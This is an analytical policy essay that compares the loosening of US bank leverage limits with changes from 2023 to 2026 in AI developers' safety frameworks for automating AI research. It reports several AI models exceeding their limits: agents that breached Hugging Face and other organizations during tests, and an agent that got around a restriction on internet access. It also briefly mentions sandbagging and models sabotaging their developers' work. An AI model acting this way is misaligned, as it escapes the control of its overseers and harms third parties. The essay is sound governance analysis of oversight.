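Studies of supervision give stronger results. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, found that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start an enforcement action against a US bank that lobbied. Because lobbying banks may differ from other banks in other ways, he used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in lobbying that have no other connection to enforcement. The banks that lobbied were also riskier and performed worse, which is evidence against the explanation that lobbying worked by showing supervisors that a bank was sound. The main doubt is that supervisors may handle large, well-connected banks in private, which data on public enforcement actions would miss.

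A European Central Bank working paper by Magdalena Ignatowski, Charlotte Werger and Josef Korte reached a similar conclusion. They studied about 780 US banks and found that those that sought influence could expect gentler treatment when their capital fell below the legal minimum, according to Central Banking's *Lobbying softens regulatory treatment of distressed banks in US, paper finds*.

These studies cover votes in Congress or decisions about single banks, whereas agencies wrote the leverage limits for a whole group of firms. The closest work on capital rules is theoretical. *On banking regulation and lobbying* models banks and politicians bargaining over campaign money and capital requirements together, and they settle on requirements that leave banks fragile. In the model, high standards set by international agreement remove the reason to lobby. This matches part of the 2025 outcome,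 in which the parent companies' leverage requirement fell to the Basel formula and no lower. But an international standard only helps if it is high enough, and US regulators had judged Basel's 3 percent inadequate in 2014.

Influence can also work through ideas. *After Dodd-Frank* describes how officials can come to accept the financial industry's concepts and tools as the framework for writing rules, and so reason as the industry does without anyone having asked a favor. The 2018 eSLR proposal could be an example, because the agencies accepted complaints they had rejected four years earlier. But the proposal's central idea, that a leverage ratio should be a backstop, came from the Basel Committee, not the banks.

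### Staff who move between regulators and banks

The popular claim that regulators go easy on banks in the hope of a job has weak support in large samples. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online CVs of about 35,000 current and former US bank regulators for *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if leniency earned them jobs. Lucca and his colleagues thought this fitted what they called "regulatory schooling", in which regulators favor complicated rules because knowing them is worth money later. They described their test as somewhat naive, and it cannot rule out favors in particular cases.

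*Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) found a similar result for the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. Those who worked in the private sector both before and after running an agency regulated more, enforced more strictly and oversaw more complex rules than the others. The sample covers the whole executive branch, so it is weak evidence about bank capital in particular. Measures of regulatory activity can also count a loosening as more regulation. The SEC's 2004 amendment was a long and intricate new rule that lowered the capital firms needed.

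Former officials seem to be useful to the firms that hire them. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) examined 420,153 people in top corporate jobs at 12,869 firms, more than half of which had at least one person with experience at a federal agency. Firms were more likely to win government contracts after appointing a regulator who had left office within the previous two years. Emery and Faccio attribute this to the former regulators' knowledge, but the simpler contracts that followed such appointments were also more likely to be renegotiated at extra cost to the government. Whether this applies to leverage limits is unknown. No study appears to have traced the careers of the officials who wrote the 2004, 2018 or 2025 rules and compared them with the positions they took.

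### Tightening after a crisis, loosening later

John Coffee's *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) describes a "Regulatory Sine Curve". A crisis makes the public angry enough for politicians to pass strict laws over the industry's objections. Public attention then fades, but the firms stay engaged and weaken the laws through lenient rules, weak enforcement and finally repeal. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". Pension funds and unions, which normally speak for investors, may side with the banks because limits on lending can cost jobs.

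The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* gives a similar account of the upswing. The winners from a new financial law are scattered and often don't know they will benefit, so restrictive laws rarely pass without a scandal or crisis.

In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), Coffee applied the theory to the years after 2008. He observed that the exact leverage ratio for a large bank "triggers no emotional or intuitive response from the public". His best example is bankers' pay, where the Dodd-Frank Act required regulators to restrain bonuses that could lead to large losses. They published draft rules in 2011 and circulated new ones in 2016, but adopted neither, and the next administration shelved the project. Correction cannot explain this outcome, because the rules never took effect and nobody had any experience of them.

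Roberta Romano, a Yale law professor, agrees that crises produce financial laws but thinks this makes them bad laws. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass* she traced the act's costly implementation to its political origins. If legislators write rules in a panic, loosening them later may be a correction. The Cato Institute's *Handicapping Financial Reform* went further and called recent regulation "a flop", citing the many North Carolina banks that had closed.

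Coffee partly agrees. He thinks Congress probably set the threshold too low when it applied the strictest supervision to banks with $50 billion of assets, but he also suspects that the 2018 threshold of $250 billion is too high. Countrywide, the largest subprime lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two. Coffee and Romano accept roughly the same curve but disagree about which point on it is the right level, so the curve alone can't show whether influence or correction explains the loosening.

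The history of US leverage limits roughly fits Coffee's theory that regulation tightens after a crisis and loosens later. The SEC wrote the modern net capital rule after a crisis and loosened it in 1982 and 2004. Regulators adopted the eSLR in 2014, six years after Lehman's failure, tried to cut it in 2018, and succeeded in 2025. But the theory is hard to refute because it allows any delay between tightening and loosening. In Coffee's examples, the delay ranges from a few years for Dodd-Frank to about half a century for the laws of the 1930s, and it was even longer for Britain's Bubble Act of 1720.

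The Bubble Act is also a poor example of a public backlash. Parliament passed it in June 1720, before the South Sea Company's shares collapsed, and Coffee himself notes that the company supported it to keep out competitors.

Coffee argued that the EU moved more slowly than the United States both in writing rules and in undoing them, because no single party can win control of it in one election. That explanation fits the timing of the American loosening in 2025 better than a gradual fading of memory does. Europe may now be loosening its rules too. In December 2025 the European Central Bank proposed merging some of the capital buffers that banks must maintain. The Veblen Institute, an advocacy group, called the proposal "analytically flawed". It says the real complexity comes from banks' use of their own risk models, and it wants standard rules to replace those models.

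### Whether equity is expensive

The correction argument for a lower leverage ratio depends on the claim that equity is an expensive way to fund assets. If so, a limit that requires a lot of equity makes safe, low-margin business unprofitable. The best-known critics of this claim are Anat Admati of Stanford and Martin Hellwig of the Max Planck Institute, who set out their case with Peter DeMarzo and Paul Pfleiderer in *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (2013).

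Shareholders demand a higher return than lenders because they bear more risk, and Admati and colleagues point out that this risk shrinks as equity grows. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets that earn 4.5 percent on average, and it can borrow at 4 percent. With $5 of equity, it pays $3.80 in interest and has $0.70 left, a 14 percent return for shareholders. With $10 of equity, it pays $3.60 and has $0.90 left, a 9 percent return.

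If a bank that borrows at the safe rate of 4 percent raises its equity from 5 to 10 percent of its assets, its borrowers need not pay more. A 1 percent fall in the assets then costs shareholders 10 percent of their money instead of 20. With half the risk, they should accept half the premium over the safe rate, 5 points instead of 10, which lowers their required return from 14 percent to 9. The bank can pay that while still earning 4.5 percent on its assets. A banker who assumes that shareholders will always want 14 percent concludes instead that the bank must earn 5 percent and charge borrowers the difference.

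Admati and her colleagues say that people confuse the remaining costs to the bank with costs to society. A bank can deduct interest from its taxable income but not dividends. In the example, replacing 5 of debt with equity removes a deduction of 0.2, which at a 21 percent tax rate costs the bank about 0.04 a year per 100 of assets. The government collects that money, so society doesn't lose it. Large banks can also borrow cheaply when lenders expect a rescue, and losing that advantage would likewise be a cost to the bank but not to society.

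Their argument weakens the complaint that banks made about the eSLR in 2013. The hypothetical dealer in that complaint seemed to earn only 2 percent on the 5 of capital behind its loan. But that capital replaces 5 of borrowing, which saves the dealer 0.2 in interest if borrowing costs 4 percent. The return is then 6 percent on a loan with almost no risk, so shareholders have little reason to insist on 10 percent.

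Admati and Hellwig also argue, in *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation*, that banks left to themselves borrow too much even by their own standards, and that equity rules help them commit to borrowing less. When a bank with existing debts adds equity, its shareholders pay the full cost, but part of the benefit goes to its lenders, whose loans become safer at the same interest rate. Shareholders therefore resist adding equity even when it would make the bank as a whole worth more. This implies that banks would object to a well-set limit about as strongly as to a badly set one, so regulators can learn little from the objection.

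Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* is otherwise admiring but expresses doubt that bank funding works this way in practice. There are good reasons for the doubt. Depositors and repo lenders accept low interest partly because they want somewhere safe to keep cash. When a bank replaces this funding with shares, it loses a cheap source of money and the public loses some of a service it values. Selling new shares is also expensive, because investors suspect that managers sell when the share price is too high.

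The banks' response to the new leverage limits also supports the reply. They borrowed less through repo and held riskier securities. If equity had cost them nothing extra, they could have issued more of it and kept the safe business.

That is good evidence that a binding leverage ratio distorts what banks hold, but it does not show that lowering the ratio is the right remedy. If Admati and Hellwig are right about costs, raising the risk-based requirement would be better. The reply is strongest for a week like the one in March 2020, when a dealer had no time to sell shares and would have needed capital already in place and permission to use it.

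## Limits on AI research automation and how they have changed, 2023 to 2026

Bank leverage limits are law, and regulators have to publish their reasons for changing them. No comparable law limits AI research automation. The limits that exist are mostly in safety frameworks, which AI developers write for themselves and can rewrite when they choose. In a safety framework, the developer promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds.

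Most of the thresholds concern models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Those dangers come mainly from people outside the company, who might misuse the model or steal its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run the model). Research automation, by contrast, can have its effect inside the company before any release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies a separate threshold on the grounds that automated AI research could speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly.

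### The thresholds of three developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have at least one threshold for research automation.

| Developer and date of framework | Threshold | What the developer does when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Publishes risk reports, with outside review in some cases, and delays development only under certain conditions about rivals |
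| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Adds security controls |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A research agent better than human scientists, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
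| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | The model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthens security and reviews safety before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Strengthens security further |

OpenAI's Critical threshold requires progress about five times as fast as in 2024, while Anthropic's requires a doubling of the pace. Google DeepMind gives no number, though its first framework, in May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example.

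In all three cases the company itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. At Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and senior management decides.

The blog post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to this arrangement. In the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside group had evaluated. Outsiders had tested the model on biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (hiding its abilities during tests). The post also complains that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level. If OpenAI followed its framework strictly, it would have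 to stop development and then write the missing standard when it most wanted to continue.

Even a threshold that outsiders can test is hard to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. Limits on research automation are harder for outsiders to check, because only a company's own staff can see how much its research has sped up.

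### Anthropic's threshold, version by version

Anthropic has revised its threshold most often and published every version. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of precautions for increasingly dangerous models, but had no threshold for AI research. Anthropic only guessed that ASL-4 might cover a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". At that point it was worried about theft of the weights rather than its own use of the model.

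| Version | Threshold for AI research | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | None, only a guess about ASL-4 | Not yet defined |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating an entry-level researcher's job, or a dramatic acceleration | ASL-3 security at least, and probably protection against theft by states |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Two thresholds: the entry-level job, and the acceleration | ASL-3 security for the entry-level job, ASL-4 security or more for the acceleration |
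| 3.0, February 2026 | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year | Reports and plans, with conditional delay |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the fastest earlier pace | Reports and plans, with conditional delay |

The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the first real threshold. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work" of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher, or if it dramatically sped up "effective scaling". Effective scaling counts both extra computing power for training and methods that use computing power more efficiently. At either point, Anthropic expected to need security that could stop a foreign state from stealing a model's weights, and a strong argument that its models were not pursuing goals of their own.

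In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two. The entry-level threshold, called AI R&D-4, covered models that could do a junior researcher's job but not much more. It required only ASL-3 security, which does not aim to stop the most capable states. Five months earlier, Anthropic had expected to require stronger security for such models. The new threshold still required an argument about the model's goals.

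Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) quantified the acceleration. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 developers multiplied their computing power by 4.2 each year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and that improvements after the main training run were worth another 3 times, for a combined gain of about 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be a gain of 35 times 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

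Anthropic (2026) announced on February 10 that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold covered models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

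Anthropic therefore removed a limit just as its models were approaching it. It kept some of what the limit had required. Version 3.0 has a separate category for AI systems with opportunities to sabotage their developer's work, and Anthropic reports on that risk whether or not a model could replace a junior researcher. But the ability to replace one no longer triggers any security requirement. Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements, and had not done so by July 2026.

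### How Anthropic tests for a doubling

In the July 2026 version, the acceleration half of the test has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would have expected without AI's help, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that even greater acceleration seems likely.

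"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline can raise the threshold a great deal. Suppose average progress was 35-fold a year but the best sustained stretch reached 60-fold. The threshold would be about 1,000-fold under the 2025 wording and 3,600-fold under the 2026 wording. The change is defensible, because an earlier burst of progress that AI systems did not contribute to should not count as automation. But it also lets Anthropic reach speeds that would have crossed its old threshold without crossing the new one.

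The July revision also addressed the case where AI tools only keep progress at its usual pace. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the usual ninefold, they have doubled the rate of progress, but outsiders would see nothing unusual. Anthropic decided that this doesn't cross the threshold, reasoning that the most likely continuation is steady progress rather than runaway acceleration. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The decision suits a test for runaway progress, but it is a weak limit on dependence, because a company could come to rely on AI for much of its research without any consequence under this half of the test.

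### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Under version 2.2, it would still have paused training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place.

Version 3.0 ended this. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations by itself. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

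- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials end, more powerful models are available.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
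- Some of the safeguards were probably beyond any single company. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the pledge and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option because loose definitions would have undermined the policy's purpose. They would have been harder for outsiders to spot than an openly dropped promise.

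Anthropic also based the new policy on the argument that if one developer pauses and others do not, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will no longer be able to do useful safety research. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it loosened its own limit in anticipation of competitive pressure.

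Two promises to delay remain, both tied to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold.

1. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their safety.

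Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival both reach the threshold in the same month. Anthropic has no lead and the rival has no strong safety case, so neither promise applies. Anthropic could go ahead after explaining in a risk report why the benefits justify the risks. If the report relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in its governance, must approve it.

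Critics of this change can cite Anthropic's own earlier policy. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not judge its models against other companies' models, and that a catastrophic risk from a rival's model did not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It would loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly, and then in consultation with governments. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world.

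*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay written in a personal capacity to defend version 3.0, predicted that people would be upset at the loss of "hard commitments". It argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is true, but the 2023 warning covered only an extreme emergency, which is a much higher bar than ordinary competition.

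Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told *TIME* that he found the change understandable but worried that without clear tripwires, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that raises the alarm. The argument about competition also has a weakness, because every developer can make it. If they all wait for one another, none meets the condition for pausing.

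Later revisions made some concessions to critics. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause when the policy did not require a pause. It also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July it reduced openness inside the company, promising a fully unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees instead of to all staff with regular clearance.

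### The clauses about rivals at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and first revised it in April 2025, dropping the distinction between "low" and "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The original version barred OpenAI from releasing a model with more than medium risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risk.

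The same revision let OpenAI "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). Fortune (2025) described the clause as covering even models with "critical" risk, and reported that safety experts were split over the revision as a whole. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

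Those conditions narrow OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has released something. But the danger from research automation can arise from unreleased models. A rival could automate its research in private without triggering the clause, and OpenAI would not know whether to respond.

Google DeepMind has said in its framework since 2025 that whether it adopts its safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies have therefore made at least part of their commitments depend on what competitors do, much as banks cited foreign rivals' lower requirements. None has published evidence that a specific rival's lower standards forced it to weaken a safeguard for research automation.

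### Measuring how much research AI does

Anthropic has since published a figure that comes closer to measuring what these thresholds are meant to limit. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" here still means working under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work, so the models were in effect assessing their own contribution.

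If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work that it leads, and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole job would take 74 percent as long and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. By this simple calculation, Claude would have to lead half the work for research speed to double. The estimate could be too low if people use the time they save for more valuable work, or too high if they spend it checking what Claude did.

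Even doubling research effort wouldn't necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold because, according to the policy, "doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress". Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and without enough of it, more ideas will not help much.

Outside checks are still limited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes an index that combines scores on many tests. Its data to September 2026 show the best score rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly the pace it had estimated earlier. The data show no sign that the pace recently doubled, although an index of test scores could miss other kinds of gains. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its results above 16 hours are unreliable.

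*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases can't show how often agents fail, and newer models have since been released. Still, the results suggest why a company might report that AI writes most of its code while people remain essential for judging which results are worth having.

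OpenAI's targets make measurement more urgent. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system were better than human scientists, it would be close to the Critical level in OpenAI's framework, at which development is supposed to stop until adequate safeguards exist.

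### What the law requires

No law in the United States or the European Union appears to cap AI research automation. Existing AI laws mainly require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act partly to the developers' own frameworks.

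SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, comes closest to requiring reports on automation. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. They don't have to report how much research the models do or how fast the work is going. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, so a developer that writes a looser framework has weaker legal obligations.

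Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, so changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy do not automatically change what a court could enforce. OpenAI has also published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sorts risks into four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Research automation is not one of them, though it could contribute to loss of control.

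### Lobbying over the bills

AI companies have fought mostly over liability, audits and reporting, since no major bill proposed to limit research automation. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over certain disasters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before they caused harm. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

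SB 53 was a more modest successor to SB 1047. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits before passing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let developers comply through federal or European arrangements instead.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the amended act while asking for a federal standard. The law takes effect in January 2027.

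In April 2026, *Wired* reported that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for some very large harms if they had published safety reports and had not acted recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

The main dispute in Congress was over whether states could regulate AI. The House voted in 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued publicly against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. OpenAI had asked for federal rules to override state laws. By September 2026 it was calling for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

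Both sides have put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. The companies and their investors clearly care about the rules, but the bills changed for several reasons, including governors' fears of losing business to other states.

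### Pauses after the 2026 incidents

Some changes since 2023 have tightened limits. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen its safeguards at every stage of training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models OpenAI meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

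Anthropic's models also breached three organizations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It paused this work even though its policy no longer included the pledge to pause.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quoted the company's decision to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference is the ordinary running of a model, and an agent without tools can't run experiments or change code. If the pause covered OpenAI's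 own research, as the wording implies, it temporarily prevented nearly all automation of that research with its best models. OpenAI later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These pauses followed visible incidents. Neither company announced that a research automation threshold had triggered a pause, and each could decide when to resume. The pauses are evidence that developers will stop work after something has gone wrong, sometimes at considerable cost, but weaker evidence that a company would stop because its research was advancing too quickly.

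### The letter, the essay and the White House accord

Employees inside the companies also pressed for a slowdown, signing a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate.

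Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

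The main weakness of the current thresholds is that only insiders can see whether a model has crossed one. Evaluators inside the companies would address this, but how useful they are will depend on whether they can see records of internal research and publish what they find. Coordinating on pace is harder because developers such as Meta would have to agree, and an agreement among competitors to slow down could raise antitrust questions.

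President Trump rejected the idea of putting brakes on AI, but on September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court. None of its reported terms sets a threshold for research automation or requires a developer to slow down.

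On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The next day the New York City Council heard testimony on AI risks from AI companies and people who had recently left them.

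## How far the banking record applies to limits on AI research automation

The companies that signed the White House accord can stop following it at any time, just as an investment bank could leave the SEC's supervision program. The other ways of loosening a leverage limit also have possible counterparts in AI research. Some of these have already happened, and the rest could happen only after a government adopted a limit that companies had reason to avoid.

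### Five ways to loosen a limit, in both fields

| In finance | Possible form in AI research | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Broker-dealers compute capital with their own risk models | Developers judge for themselves whether a model has reached a threshold | Yes, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Regulators leave Treasuries and reserves out of the count | Research stops counting as automated because a person approves it | Only possible, because no rule yet counts automated research |
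| The limit covers the broker-dealer but not its parent | Rules cover public release but not use inside the company | Partly |
| Regulators grant temporary relief | A developer gets an exception for national security or to match a rival | Clauses about rivals exist, but a national security exception is only possible |
| Firms can leave the program | Developers can drop voluntary commitments | Yes, when Anthropic ended its pledge to pause |

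AI developers' judgments about whether they have crossed their own thresholds most closely resemble the 2004 option that let broker-dealers use their own risk models to calculate capital, but they are a weaker check. A broker-dealer had to check its model against actual trading losses. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that automation has not doubled the pace of its research, no loss in its accounts will reveal the mistake. Bank supervisors also publish guidance on how banks should check their models, but the 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

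Human approval could exempt AI work from a limit on research automation, much as the 2020 exclusion exempted Treasuries from a leverage limit. Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a share of its research, meaning that Claude does most of a task while a person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do this without understanding the work. Suppose a law let AI systems do at most 10 percent of a developer's research without human approval, and agents in fact did 60 percent. The developer could comply by having employees approve five-sixths of the agents' work, however briefly they looked at it. Some approval is already brief. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, reviewers leave fewer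 comments per line as the volume of code grows. This only suggests that review is becoming less thorough, since a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting.

The net capital rule covered the broker-dealer, but the riskiest business often took place elsewhere in the group. A rule on the public release of AI models has a similar gap because, as Toner and colleagues found, developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Several of the 2026 incidents involved models that the public could not yet use. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have restricted release, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed framework centered on government evaluation before release. California's SB 53 closes part of the gap because its reporting duty covers internal use.

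OpenAI's clause about rivals resembles temporary relief from a leverage limit, except that it has no end date. No developer appears to have announced using such a clause. A national security exception would matter only if a binding limit existed.

An AI developer also has less to lose by dropping a commitment than an investment bank had by leaving the 2004 program. The bank would have lost its smaller capital deductions, while the developer risks mainly its reputation.

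### Where the two fields differ

Investment banks published audited accounts, with assets and equity in dollars, for years before and after the 2004 rule change, so economists could test the claim that it raised leverage. AI research automation has no comparable unit of measurement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computing, and how often AI systems subvert the work. It recommends using the metrics together because each is imperfect.

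Without a common unit, a developer can loosen a limit with little risk that outsiders will notice, and it is harder to show that any particular limit is the right one. Bodkin and colleagues cite Field, Douglas and Krueger's survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of runaway progress.

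Bank regulators also have decades of losses to learn from, and they drew on figures from before the crisis when they set the eSLR. AI developers have had security incidents but no known catastrophe from automated research, so anyone who sets a limit has to rely on forecasts. That calls for modesty about the number, but it is a poor reason to wait for losses, because the worst outcomes people fear from AI would leave no chance to write a better rule afterward.

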